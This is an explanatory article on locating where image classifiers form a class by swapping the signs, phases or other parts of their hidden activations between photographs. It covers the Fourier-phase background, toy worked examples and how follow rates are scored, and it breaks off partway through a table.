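# Locating where image networks form a class by swapping parts of their hidden activations

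## Image networks, hidden layers and the argument from swapping

An image classifier is a program that takes in a photograph and outputs one category from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "car". Almost all current classifiers are neural networks, which compute the answer in a long series of steps called layers. Suppose a researcher runs such a network on a photo of a dog and records the numbers at a middle layer, then does the same with a photo of a car. The researcher then combines the sizes of the numbers from the dog photo with the signs of the numbers from the car photo. If the dog photo gave 2.0 and the car photo gave −0.3 in the same position, the new number is −2.0. When the remaining layers run on this mixture, the network outputs "car".

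The numbers at a layer are the network's activations for that image. The mixture is a mixed state, and the two photographs are its donors: the dog photo donates the sizes, or magnitudes, and the car photo donates the signs. Yıldırım (2026), in *The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations*, carried out swaps of this kind on 2,488 pairs of photographs in four trained networks with 100 possible classes. Near the end of the chain, the output named the class of the sign donor in 75 to 91% of cases, depending on the network, against 1% by chance. (One of the four computes with complex numbers, where an angle, the phase, takes the place of the sign.)

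The networks differed in how early the swap began to work. In one, the output followed the signs from the first block of layers onward, and in another only in the last few blocks. Whether this means that the first network forms a class early and the second one late depends on how these networks compute and on what a swap can prove.

### How an image classifier computes

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels enters the network as about 150,000 numbers, three for each pixel. Each layer applies a calculation to the numbers it receives and passes on the results, called activations. Training on labelled photographs sets the weights in these calculations. The weights don't change afterwards, so the same photograph always gives the same activations.

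In a convolutional network, each layer's activations form a grid of locations, with one number per channel at each location. A channel responds to one kind of pattern, perhaps a vertical edge in an early layer or something like fur in a later one, and its values across the grid make up a feature map. In later layers, the grid is coarser and there are more channels. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network and one of the four in Yıldırım's study, ends with a grid of 7 by 7 locations and 2,048 channels.

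Between the weighted sums stands a simple non-linear step, without which the whole chain would collapse into a single weighted sum. In ResNet-50 this step is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the others alone. ResNet-50 also has residual connections. A block of layers does not compute its output from scratch. It computes a change and adds it to what came in:

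output = ReLU(input + change)

The sum contains both positive and negative numbers just before this ReLU, but no negative numbers just after it. A researcher who wants to swap signs therefore has to specify the site, meaning the exact point in the computation where the swap takes place, as well as the block.

After the last block, the network applies global average pooling, which takes the mean of each feature map over all its locations. This leaves one number per channel and discards where anything was in the picture. A final linear layer then computes each class's score as a weighted sum of these means, and the network outputs the class with the highest score.

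Vision transformers, the other main family, cut the image into square patches and treat the patches as a sequence. An image of width W and height H yields N = WH/P² patches of P by P pixels (*Do Transformers Understand Ancient Roman Coin Motifs Better than CNNs?*, 2026). ViT-B/16, the transformer in Yıldırım's study, uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels and has 196 of them, in a 14 by 14 grid. Each patch becomes a token, a list of 768 numbers. In every block, an operation called attention lets tokens draw information from one another, and residual connections add the result to what each token already held. No ReLU follows this addition, so the running sum keeps both positive and negative values throughout.

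ViT-B/16 has one more token, the class token, which does not represent a patch. It starts out the same for every image and collects information from the patches block by block, and the final linear layer computes the class from this token alone. The remaining two networks, GFNet and PRISM2D, are smaller models that Yıldırım trained for the study. They also work on patches but have no class token, and average over the grid before the final layer.

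### Why looking at the activations is not enough

A layer's activations can differ between classes without the difference affecting the network's output, so recording them may not show where the network forms a class. For example, one could record the activations at some layer for thousands of photographs and train a simple classifier (a linear probe) on them to tell dogs from cars. The probe may well succeed even if the network does not use the difference.

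Suppose a layer has two units, both of which are positive for dogs and negative for cars, and the next layer multiplies the first unit by 1 and the second by 0. An observer can read the class perfectly from either unit, but the second has no effect on anything that follows. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point formally, with a network in which a probe recovers information that plays no causal role by construction. Real networks contain less tidy cases. Dogs often stand on grass, so a layer that registers grass will separate many dogs from many cars whether or not later layers use that information.

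To find out what the later layers use, a researcher has to change an activation and see whether the output changes. In the toy layer, flipping the sign of the first unit turns "dog" into "car", and flipping the second does nothing. Neural networks are unusually well suited to this sort of experiment. A researcher can run the same network on the same photograph twice, change one number the second time, and attribute any difference in the output to that number. A doctor testing a drug has to compare groups of patients, because no one can observe the same patient with and without the drug at the same moment.

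The simplest way to replace the original activations is to set them to zero, which is called ablation. This shows that the activations mattered, but not which of the many things they encode mattered. Activation patching instead replaces them with activations that the network computed for another input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* illustrates the advantage with a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark but keeps the language, grammar and type of question the same. If the answer moves towards "Paris", the patched activations carry information about the landmark.

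### From drug trials to swapped activations

The idea comes from medical statistics. A drug can act on a disease directly, and it can also cause headaches, for which patients take aspirin, which also affects the disease. Causal mediation analysis separates the two routes. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied it to language models, treating a neuron like the aspirin. In one example, they gave GPT-2 the unfinished sentence "The nurse said that", and it assigned "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" about 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio rose to 13.1. To measure how much of this change passes through a given neuron, they kept "nurse", set only that neuron to the value it takes for "man", and computed the ratio again. The resulting change is the neuron's indirect effect. Mueller,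 Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, credit this work with popularising causal methods in a field that had relied mostly on visualisation and probes.

In the same month, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, used a method that they and their co-authors later named interchange interventions. The method runs a network on two inputs and replaces an internal state in one run with the corresponding state from the other. Their 2021 follow-up paper illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers. To test whether a certain location holds the sum of the first two, one runs the network on 1, 2 and 3 but inserts at that location what the network computed there for 4, 5 and 6. If the location does hold that sum, the output is 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. An output of 6 would mean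 that the location made no difference, and 15 would mean that it carried all three numbers.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022) soon applied the method to image networks in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*. They used ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on a puzzle made of four handwritten digits in a two-by-two grid. The top-left digit determines which of the other three is the correct answer. A digit from 0 to 3 selects the top right, 4 to 6 the bottom left and 7 to 9 the bottom right. They divided the activations of an early layer into four quadrants, replaced one quadrant with one from a second image, and checked whether the network gave the correct answer for the new combination of digits. After ordinary training, it did so 88.8% of the time on the training images, but only 20.6% of the time on test images with digits in positions where they had never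 appeared in training. The network failed at the puzzle on those test images even without a swap, so the low figure is weak evidence of where it stored the digits. The paper's main purpose was to use the swaps as a training signal, which raised the test figure to about 95%.

Researchers now use the terms more or less interchangeably, and Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, propose treating "activation patch" and "interchange intervention" as synonyms. Patching has also become common in work on images. In models that answer questions about pictures, *Getting to the Point* (2026) replaces the hidden representations of one image with those of another, layer by layer, and counts how often the answer still matches the original image. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) alters a vision transformer's activations along a single direction that tracks how far surfaces are from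 the camera. An alteration at layer 8 kept 76% of its effect one layer later, while one at layer 1 kept only 12%, because later blocks partly overwrite the signal and recompute it.

### The argument from swapping

Swapping all the activations at a layer of an image classifier would not show where the class forms. The later layers receive only these activations, so if they all come from a photo of a car, the output is the same as for that photo. This holds at every layer, including the input pixels, so a complete swap cannot distinguish an early layer from a late one. Only a partial swap can, because both images then affect the output.

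In the digit puzzle, the swapped part was a quadrant, which corresponds to a known piece of the picture. Yıldırım's swap instead takes one component, the signs or phases, from every unit involved and leaves the magnitudes behind. It is modelled on a 1981 experiment in which Alan Oppenheim and Jae Lim combined the magnitudes of one picture's frequencies with the phases of another's and found that people recognised the second picture. Nobody knows in advance what the signs in the middle of a network represent, so no rule predicts the output of each swap, as one did for the digits. The experiment records whether the output is the class of image A, the class of image B or some third class.

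From such records Yıldırım concludes that the vision transformer commits to a sign-based code for the class in its first block, and that ResNet-50 makes the class available to its final layer only in its last blocks. The step from "the output follows B" to "the class is formed here" needs five premises:

1. At the chosen layer, the experimenter can isolate the component, so that the mixed state has the signs of image B and in every other respect the activations of image A.
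2. When the remaining layers run on the mixed state, the output follows the donor of the component: it names B's class, and does so for most pairs of images.
3. Neither geometry nor the architecture guarantees this outcome. It would mean little if the mixed state were almost identical to B's own activations, or if the way the network reads out its answer left A's contribution no route to the output.
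4. The network treats the mixed state as it treats natural ones, the states that real photographs produce. No photograph need ever give rise to the sizes of a dog with the signs of a car. Geiger, Wu and colleagues point out that a swap in one of their own small examples puts the network in a state that no input could bring about.
5. If a component at a layer is enough to fix the output, the network has formed the class at that layer.

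The first four premises together support the causal claim that, at one layer of one network, the signs are enough to determine the output, and do so through the computation the network performs on ordinary photographs. Experiments can provide evidence about each of these premises, and the results may differ between networks and layers. The fifth premise turns the causal claim into a claim about location. Counting outputs cannot settle it alone, because it depends on what it means for a network to have formed a class.

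## Splitting a layer's activations into parts that can be swapped

### Why the swap has to be partial

A complete swap gives the donor's output at every layer, and a line of algebra makes this exact. Cutting a network f at any layer splits it into f₁, which turns an image into the activations h, and f₂, which turns those activations into class scores. If image B's activations h_B replace all of image A's activations h_A, the scores are

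f₂(h_B) = f₂(f₁(B)) = f(B)

This uses no fact about training, so it would hold even in a network with random weights.

The argument requires h to include every number the later layers receive. The grid of activations between two blocks of ResNet-50 meets this condition. No single layer inside a block does, because the residual connection carries the block's input past the inner layers. Replacing all the activations at an inner layer therefore still lets information from image A reach the later layers. In ViT-B/16, the complete state consists of 197 tokens, so swapping the 196 patch tokens replaces only part of it.

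*Conductance*, the measure in *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018), credits each neuron with a share of the difference between two predictions, and the shares in any hidden layer add up to the whole difference. In the terms of *Causal Abstraction*, by Geiger and colleagues, a full layer always completely mediates a change of input, meaning that the entire effect on the output passes through it. Layers can differ only in how the effect is spread among their parts, which a partial swap measures. Swapping a full layer is still a useful test of the code, because there is a bug if the swap does not reproduce B's scores.

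A partial swap needs a rule for splitting activations into components and a matching rule for recombining them. If both components come from A, recombining them must give h_A again. Many rules satisfy this condition, and the one used in Yıldırım's study comes from the 1981 experiment on photographs.

### The 1981 experiment

The Fourier transform writes a picture as a sum of waves, which are regular patterns of light and dark stripes. For each wave, with its own spacing and direction ω, the transform gives a complex number:

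F(ω) = |F(ω)| · e^(iθ(ω))

The magnitude |F(ω)| is the contrast of the stripes. The phase θ(ω) is their offset, which determines where the light stripes fall.

Oppenheim and Lim (1981), in *The Importance of Phase in Signals*, computed the magnitudes and phases of two photographs, combined the magnitudes of one with the phases of the other, and turned the result back into a picture. They also made the reverse combination. Each picture resembled the photograph that had supplied its phases. When they made the same exchange between two recorded sentences, the resulting speech most closely resembled the sentence that had supplied the phases. They judged the pictures by eye and reported no formal recognition test, though the effect is large enough to see at a glance.

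In other versions they altered a single photograph. Setting all its phases to zero while keeping its magnitudes made it unrecognisable. When they instead kept the phases and set all magnitudes to one, many features remained, against what looked like noise. Combining the phases with the average magnitudes of five unrelated pictures gave a somewhat more natural result.

Crystallographers had done much the same twenty years earlier, because X-ray diffraction measures the magnitudes of a crystal's Fourier transform but not the phases. To check a proposed structure, they calculated the phases it would produce, combined them with the measured magnitudes, and looked for peaks where the structure placed its atoms. Ramachandran and Srinivasan (1961), in *An apparent paradox in crystal structure analysis*, combined the magnitudes of one structure with the phases of another. Srinivasan (1961), in *The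 significance of the phase synthesis*, replaced the correct magnitudes with four alternatives: a typical (root mean square) value, a random selection from the correct set, values as anti-correlated with the correct ones as possible, and the magnitudes of a different structure. The phases mattered more in every case. In an example that Oppenheim and Lim reproduce, a map of the compound L-tyrosine hydrochloride built with its own phases and another structure's magnitudes still showed the compound's atoms in roughly the right places.

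This was a problem for the crystallographers' check, because the wrong phases from a wrong structure can produce peaks in the expected places whatever the measured magnitudes are. It also shows why more than one kind of replacement is needed. Another structure's magnitudes add their own information, while a constant or average magnitude only removes information. Yıldırım's controls inside networks repeat the replacements with unit and average magnitudes.

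### Why phase preserves edges, and when it does not

Moving a picture sideways by a distance s multiplies each F(ω) by e^(−iωs). This changes the phases but not the magnitudes, so the magnitudes don't record where the picture's contents lie as a whole. The positions of features within the picture also depend on phase. A sharp edge forms where waves of many different spacings line up, and it disappears if their offsets change independently. *Modelling local phase of images and textures* (2018) calls this alignment phase coherence.

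Oppenheim and Lim add an argument about filtering. Setting every magnitude to one means dividing F(ω) by |F(ω)|. In photographs, the magnitudes are largest for broad waves and fall off for fine ones, so the division strengthens fine detail, including edges and lines, without moving it. Unlike an ordinary filter, the division depends on the picture itself, and it can remove features that matter. Oppenheim and Lim considered none of their explanations general or conclusive.

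They also report that phase alone can determine a picture up to its overall brightness, if the picture has a finite frame and meets a technical condition that rules out certain symmetries. One algorithm starts from the phases with all magnitudes set to one, then repeatedly blanks everything outside the known frame and restores the correct phases. After 50 rounds, a 128-by-128-pixel picture was indistinguishable from the original. The transform must have twice as many points in each direction as the picture. A transform of the same size gives only about half as many independent phases as there are pixels, too few to determine every pixel. At that size, phase and magnitude contain about equally many numbers, so phase does not dominate the ordinary swap merely by having more of them.

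Phase does not always dominate, however. A steady vowel is recognisable by its strong resonances at a few frequencies. The magnitudes store these resonances, so setting every magnitude to one removes them. Oppenheim, Lim and colleagues (1979) therefore proposed in *Phase in Speech and Pictures* that a sound or picture stays recognisable without its original magnitudes if those magnitudes vary smoothly from one frequency to the next.

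Some textures break this condition. Regular stripes have nearly all their contrast at a few frequencies. If one combines their magnitudes with the phases of a face, the picture still shows stripes, because the few strong waves dominate and the face's phases can only shift them. *Amplitude swapping*, a programming demonstration by Peter Kovesi, gives this exception for textures with concentrated spectra. Fine, irregular textures without salient details are another exception. Raad, Davy and colleagues (2017), in *A survey of exemplar-based texture synthesis*, describe a method that produces a convincing new sample of such a texture by randomising all its phases. The method fails on textures with larger visible structures. Textures in general do not depend mainly on magnitude, either. In *The Importance of Phase to Texture Similarity* (2017), phase mattered more than magnitude to people's judgements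 of how alike two textures were, although it mattered less to the 51 sets of computer-vision features tested on the same task.

### Swapping angles and signs in a layer

The symbols h_A and h_B stand for the activations of the two images at one site in the network, and h̃ stands for the mixed state. The formulas apply to each position separately unless otherwise noted.

The most direct counterpart of Fourier phase occurs in PRISM2D, whose activations are complex numbers. Dividing a complex number by its size leaves a number of size one with the same angle, so the *complex channel phase* swap is

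h̃ = |h_A| · h_B / |h_B|

If A's activation is 3 + 4i, its size is 5. If B's is −2i, its angle points straight down. Combining A's size with B's angle gives −5i. PRISM2D was designed around the distinction between size and angle. According to Yıldırım, the network's non-linear step changes sizes but not angles, and its gates multiply complex numbers, which multiplies the sizes and adds the angles. The swap therefore separates quantities that the network's operations also treat differently.

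A real number has only two possible directions, positive and negative. This gives the *sign swap*:

h̃ = |h_A| · sign(h_B)

This method works in any network whose activations include both positive and negative values, and Yıldırım uses it to compare all four architectures. It makes little sense just after a ReLU, where no activation is negative.

A small example shows what the sign swap does. Suppose a layer has four activations, and the network computes a "dog" score by adding the first two and a "car" score by adding the last two:

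- Image A gives (3, 1, −2, 1). The dog score is 4 and the car score is −1, so the output is "dog".
- Image B gives (1, −2, 4, 1). The dog score is −1 and the car score is 5, so the output is "car".
- A's sizes with B's signs give (3, −1, 2, 1). The scores are 2 and 3, so the output is "car".
- B's sizes with A's signs give (1, 2, −4, 1). The scores are 3 and −3, so the output is "dog".

Both mixed states follow the sign donor, although A and B already had the same sign in two of the four positions. The result also depends on the sizes. If A's first activation is 6 instead of 3, A's sizes with B's signs give (6, −1, 2, 1), with a dog score of 5 and a car score of 3, so this mixed state follows the magnitude donor. The reverse mixed state, (1, 2, −4, 1), is unchanged and still follows the sign donor. Because one pair of images can give conflicting evidence about which component matters, a researcher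 has to test many pairs.

### Swapping across locations

The *spatial Fourier phase* swap applies the 1981 procedure to a feature map instead of a photograph. For each channel, the researcher computes the two-dimensional Fourier transform H of its values over the grid, combines A's magnitudes with B's phases, and transforms back:

h̃ = F⁻¹( |H_A| · H_B / |H_B| )

Here F⁻¹ is the inverse transform. In ViT-B/16, this applies only to the 14 by 14 grid of patch tokens, not to the class token. Unlike ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, GFNet and PRISM2D compute such a transform in their own layers, so Yıldırım could also swap phases within that computation.

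A single Fourier coefficient, the DC term, belongs to the wave of zero frequency, which is constant over the whole grid. (The name comes from "direct current", the electrical current that does not oscillate.) It equals the channel's mean μ multiplied by the number of locations. Swapping the *DC term* therefore replaces one mean with another:

h̃ = h_A − μ(h_A) + μ(h_B)

The complementary swap, h̃ = h_B − μ(h_B) + μ(h_A), keeps A's mean and takes all other frequencies from B. This splits the activations by frequency, and the mean's size and sign both come from the same donor.

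Researchers had exchanged channel means between images before, for a different purpose. *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization* (2017) gives each channel of one picture the mean and variance of the same channel in another, then decodes the result into a new picture, to transfer style, such as brushstrokes, while keeping the content. *Permuted AdaIN* (2020) applied the exchange to image classification to reduce the influence of such global statistics. These methods treat the channel mean as style, whereas ResNet-50 computes its class scores from the channel means at the end of the network. What a component represents can evidently depend on the depth and on the network.

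A *mask swap* selects locations or tokens. The mask M is 1 wherever B's activations should replace A's and 0 elsewhere:

h̃ = (1 − M) · h_A + M · h_B

The quadrants in the handwritten-digit puzzle were masks of this kind. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) use the formula with a closely matched donor, a copy of the same photograph with one visual cue removed, such as the background behind a bird. They map the cue's outline onto the corresponding grid locations or patch tokens and replace only those. The rest of the scene stays nearly the same, so the swap measures the influence of that one cue.

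### Searching for the component

All of these rules are fixed before the experiment. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced a method that searches for the component instead, called distributed alignment search. It rotates the activations into new coordinates, swaps the first k of these and rotates back. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, write this compactly, here with R for the rotation:

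h̃ = R⁻¹( (I − D) R h_A + D R h_B )

Here h_A and h_B are whole vectors, I is the identity matrix, and D is a matrix with k ones on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. If R = I, the formula describes an ordinary swap of k individual neurons.

To find R, the researcher first needs a hypothesis about what the component represents, since this determines the correct output for each swap. Gradient descent then adjusts R, while the network's weights stay fixed, until the network's outputs match the correct ones as often as possible. Because a full rotation matrix takes a lot of computation for a large layer, *RAVEL* (2024) learns only the k directions that make up the component.

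Geiger and colleagues illustrate the need for a rotation with a tiny network that outputs "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. Its two hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and the output is "true" if the units add up to more than 1.8. For the inputs 0 and 1, the units are −0.34 and 0.94. Suppose a researcher believes the first unit represents the first input and replaces its value with 0.60, the value it has when both inputs are 1. The output should become "true", but the sum is only 1.54, so the output stays "false". If the researcher undoes the rotation before swapping, each coordinate equals one input and the swap works as predicted.

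They found a similar gap in a trained network that compares two pairs of objects and determines whether both pairs match or both differ. Swapping learned subspaces in its first layer gave the predicted output in up to 100% of cases, compared with 60% for the best groups of neurons found by brute-force search. But a search that optimises for a certain output may also find directions that produce it in ways the network does not normally use. The fixed splits are safer in this one respect, because nobody adjusts them to make the output follow B.

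### One pair of states, seven swaps

We can try all of the real-valued splits on the toy layer. Suppose its first two activations are one channel's values at a left and a right location, and its last two are another channel's values at the same locations. With only two locations, the Fourier transform of a channel consists of the sum and the difference of its two values, and their phases are signs. For the learned subspace, the table uses the single direction (1, 1, −1, −1), which measures the difference between the dog and car scores. A, whose activations are (3, 1, −2, 1), supplies everything that does not come from B.

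| Taken from B | Mixed state | Dog score | Car score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs | (3, −1, 2, 1) | 2 | 3 | car |
| Spatial Fourier phases | (−1, −3, 2, −1) | −4 | 1 | car |
| DC terms | (0.5, −1.5, 1, 4) | −1 | 5 | car |
| All frequencies except DC | (3.5, 0.5, 1, −2) | 4 | −1 | dog |
| Left location | (1, 1, 4, 1) | 2 | 5 | car |
| Right location | (3, −2, −2, 1) | 1 | −1 | dog |
| One direction | (0.25, −1.75, 0.75, 3.75) | −1.5 | 4.5 | car |

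The activations and the readout are the same in every row, yet the output is B's class in five rows and A's in two. The DC swap reproduces B's scores exactly because the toy readout sums each channel over its locations and so depends only on the means. If A's first activation were 6 instead of 3, the sign swap would give "dog", but the DC swap would still give "car".

Each swap in the last five rows replaces part of h_A by adding P(h_B − h_A), where P is a projection, an operation that keeps one part of a vector and removes the rest. When the readout is linear, the change in each score is a sum of contributions from the replaced part. Sign and phase swaps instead multiply a quantity from A by a quantity from B, so even with a linear readout, the effect of B's signs depends on A's sizes.

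### Signs depend on the coordinates

For example, suppose two units have the values (4, 1) for a dog and (1, −3) for a car, and a readout outputs "dog" if their sum is positive. The sum is 5 for the dog and −2 for the car. Combining the dog's sizes with the car's signs gives (4, −1), whose sum is 3, so the output stays "dog".

Rotating the two units by 45 degrees changes the dog's activations to about (3.54, −2.12) and the car's to about (−1.41, −2.83). The readout is adjusted to match, so it now multiplies the first unit by 1.41 and ignores the second. Every photograph still gets the same score, including 5 for the dog and −2 for the car. But the sign swap now gives (−3.54, −2.12), which scores −5, so the output is "car". Two networks that give the same score to every possible photograph can therefore respond differently to the same sign swap.

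Transformers allow rotations of nearly this kind. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) shows that multiplying the running sum of activations by a rotation Q cancels out if the weights applied to that sum are multiplied by the inverse of Q. The only obstacle is the normalisation step, which rescales the activations before each block uses them. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that, in an idealised class of networks, two networks can represent the same information at a layer even when no coordinate of one corresponds to a coordinate of the other.

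The coordinates are not entirely arbitrary. Normalisation scales each channel separately, and *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) notes that trained transformers develop preferred coordinates, an effect attributed to Adam, a common training algorithm. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) found that separately trained networks tend towards shared coordinates when they have the same frozen early layers, which suggests that later layers partly inherit their coordinates from earlier ones.

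The sign swap therefore has a firmer basis in ResNet-50 than in ViT-B/16. A ReLU acts on each channel separately and treats positive and negative values differently, so a general rotation just before it would change what the network computes. In ViT-B/16, a successful sign swap is still a causal result about that network, but it may depend as much on the coordinates in which the network stores the class as on whether the class is there. DC and location swaps avoid this problem because they treat all channels alike, so rotating the channels doesn't change the result.

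### One word for several operations

Yıldırım calls the swapped component "phase" in all four networks but cautions that the term covers a family of related codes. A complex channel phase is an angle, and each activation has its own. A sign is one bit per activation that records whether the value is above or below zero. A spatial Fourier phase belongs to a whole feature map, so changing one alters the map's values at nearly every location. Fourier phase mostly encodes where in the picture a feature occurs, whereas a channel's sign carries more information about which features are present. The two coincide when a feature map has only one location, because its only frequency is then the DC term, whose phase is the sign of the single activation.

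In the 1981 result, phase preserves the positions of edges because edges form where waves align. This explanation can also apply to a feature map, at least in early layers, where the map still resembles the image. But it gives no reason to expect the signs of a class token's 768 channels to determine the class, because the token has no spatial arrangement.

In speech, the length of the segment determines whether phase or magnitude preserves the words. A whole sentence remains intelligible when its phases are kept and all its magnitudes are set to one. Oppenheim, Lim and colleagues reported the reverse for the same words and the same mathematical operation when the speech was synthesised from short segments. Correct magnitudes with zero phase gave highly intelligible speech, while correct phases with uniform magnitudes made it almost completely unintelligible.

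For the same reason, the depth at which a class appears to form can depend on how the activations are split. Suppose that one layer of a network stores the class in the average sizes of certain channels, and the next layer rotates the channels so that the class now determines their signs. A DC swap would succeed at both layers, and a sign swap perhaps only at the second. A researcher who used only the sign swap might conclude that the class forms at the second layer, although that layer only changed the coordinates. Such disagreements occur in trained networks. Yıldırım found that in ResNet-50, swapping spatial phases works best in the early blocks and swapping signs only in the last ones.

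## Scoring which image the output follows, layer by layer

Comparing swaps across layers and networks requires a score that applies to all of them. For swaps at each layer, Yıldırım counts how often the final output matches each donor's class, then plots the counts against depth. These counts are the evidence for the second premise of the argument from swapping, that the output follows the component's donor.

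### The protocol

The photographs come from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet with 126,689 training images and 5,000 validation images. Yıldırım shuffled the validation images, went through them in order and paired neighbours whenever their classes differed. This gave 2,488 pairs and used all but 24 of the images. At each layer, every pair yields two mixed states, one with A's magnitudes and B's phases (or signs) and one with the roles reversed. This makes 4,976 outputs per layer.

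Yıldırım reports how often the output matches the class of the phase donor, the class of the magnitude donor, or neither. The two donors always belong to different classes, so the three rates add up to 100%. Chance is 1% for each donor.

PRISM2D and GFNet have 100 output classes. ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 have 1,000 because they were trained on the full ImageNet collection, so Yıldırım discards the other 900 scores before picking the highest. This can raise a follow rate but never lower it. If B's class has the highest of all 1,000 scores, it is still picked, and it is also picked if every class that scored higher was discarded.

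*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Convolutional networks predicted the shape's class in 4% of cases when all classes were available and in 20% when the choice was limited to the test's 16 broad classes. The distortion is probably smaller with 100 classes than with 16, but the follow rates of ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 do include some of it.

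### Reading a follow rate

The score compares the output with the donor's true class, but the networks misclassify some photographs even without a swap. If a swap replaced all of A's activations with B's, the follow rate would equal the network's accuracy on unaltered photographs (its clean accuracy). Clean accuracy is therefore roughly the highest follow rate to expect.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Follow rate at the last block | Follow rate as a share of clean accuracy |
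|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM2D | about 78% | 76% | 97% |
| GFNet | about 78% | 75% | 96% |
| ViT-B/16 | about 93% | 91% | 98% |
| ResNet-50 | about 93% | 88% | 95% |

The 16-point gap between GFNet and ViT-B/16 almost disappears in the last column. GFNet follows the sign donor less often mainly because it recognises fewer photographs in the first place.

Scores can exceed the ceiling because a mixed state can produce the right class for a photograph that the network gets wrong by itself. PRISM2D reached 84.3% in one of Yıldırım's controls, which uses a third image as phase donor. Scoring each output against the network's own answer for the donor would avoid the problem and put the ceiling at exactly 100%.

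If we treat the mixed states as independent, the standard error of a follow rate p is √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 0.6 percentage points for p = 0.76 and n = 4,976. The two mixed states in a pair share both photographs, so they are not fully independent, and the standard error could be as high as about 0.9 points. The final rates of PRISM2D and GFNet, 76% and 75%, are therefore too close to rank. The standard error covers only the choice of photographs. Yıldırım trained each of these two networks once, and a second run with a different random seed might shift the whole curve.

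The "other" rate also has a baseline, because PRISM2D misclassifies about 22% of unaltered photographs. When its output follows the phase donor in 76% of cases and the magnitude donor in less than 1%, the "other" rate is about 23%, so the swap adds almost no confusion.

A much higher "other" rate would mean that the mixed state has lost A's class without gaining B's. This could happen because the class depends on both components together, or because the mixture is so unlike ordinary activations that the later layers respond to it more or less arbitrarily. The "other" rate alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

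### Counting winners or measuring margins

Top-class scoring records only which class scores highest. The main alternative is the logit difference, which is the logit (raw score) of B's class minus that of A's class. The two measures can disagree, as the toy layer from the previous section shows.

For image A, the dog score was 4 and the car score was −1, so the car score minus the dog score was −5. For image B, this difference was 6. Combining A's sizes with B's signs gave a dog score of 2 and a car score of 3, a difference of 1. The sign swap thus covered 6 of the 11 points between A and B, or 55%, but top-class scoring counts it as a complete success because "car" scored higher. When A's first activation was 6 instead of 3, the swap moved the difference from −8 to −2, which is 6 of 14 points, or 43%. Top-class scoring counts this as a complete failure because "dog" still scored higher.

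Counting how often the output follows each image exaggerates changes that happen to cross the threshold and misses large changes that don't. *How to use and interpret activation patching* therefore recommends using several metrics, including at least one that is continuous and roughly linear in the logits.

The threshold can make a depth curve rise steeply even when the underlying effect grows steadily. Suppose that B's signs cover 5% of the distance at the first layer, 15% at the second, and so on in equal steps, and that every pair of images behaves alike. The follow rate would be 0% up to the fifth layer and 100% from the sixth, even though the distance covered grows by the same amount from each layer to the next. Real pairs cross the threshold at different layers, which smooths the curve, but a steep rise is still weak evidence of a sudden change in the computation.

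Logit differences can also mislead, because they compare only two of the 100 classes. If a mixed state scores 2 for "dog", 3 for "car" and 9 for "boat", the difference favours B although the network outputs "boat". Under the three rates, this case would correctly count as "other". Yıldırım's depth curves use top-class counts throughout, so they show which class wins at each layer but not by how much.

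### The curves for PRISM2D, GFNet and ViT

By default, Yıldırım swaps the activations that enter a block. PRISM2D has ten blocks, numbered 0 to 9. When the angles of its complex activations come from B, the output follows B in about 76% of cases by layer 2 and stays near that level. It follows the magnitude donor in less than 1% of cases. The more exact figures given for one of the controls are 72.2% at layer 2 and 75.9% at layer 9, so the curve still rises slightly after layer 2.

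Yıldırım tested GFNet, which has twelve blocks and real-valued activations, with two splits. Swapping spatial Fourier phases reaches 72%, and swapping signs reaches 75%. Both curves rise through the early and middle blocks, and the magnitude donor again has almost no influence on the class.

PRISM2D and GFNet each have about 7 million weights and a clean accuracy of about 78%, and both trained on the same images with nearly the same recipe. Yıldırım therefore treats differences between them as effects of complex versus real activations. But an angle holds more information than a sign, so the PRISM2D swap transfers more about B per activation than the GFNet swap does. That alone could make PRISM2D reach its plateau earlier, even if both networks identified the class at the same pace.

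In ViT-B/16, the sign swap covers all 197 tokens, including the class token. The output follows the sign donor from the first block onward, and the rate rises steadily to 91% at the last block. Yıldırım concludes from this early start that the network commits to a sign code in its first block. Swapping spatial phases in the patch tokens gives a different curve, which dips in the late blocks because of how this network reads out its answer.

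That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the first block's input. There, each patch token is only a weighted sum of one patch's pixels plus a code for its position, and the class token is the same for every image. No information has passed between patches, so no token yet encodes that an ear, a snout and a tail occur in the same photograph. If the first point on the curve belongs to this site, the signs must contain enough of B's picture for the next twelve blocks to recognise it, since the class cannot have formed yet.

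If the point belongs to the output of the first block instead, patches have exchanged information once and eleven blocks remain. In either case, a high follow rate at an early layer is evidence about what the rest of the network can recover from B's signs. The same rate at the last block is much better evidence that the signs already determine the class, because little computation remains.

### Three ways to name a layer

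A curve does not name a layer until someone chooses a rule for reading it. Take an invented network with twelve blocks and the following follow rates:

| Block | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow rate (%) | 2 | 6 | 15 | 31 | 48 | 60 | 68 | 72 | 74 | 75 | 75 | 75 |

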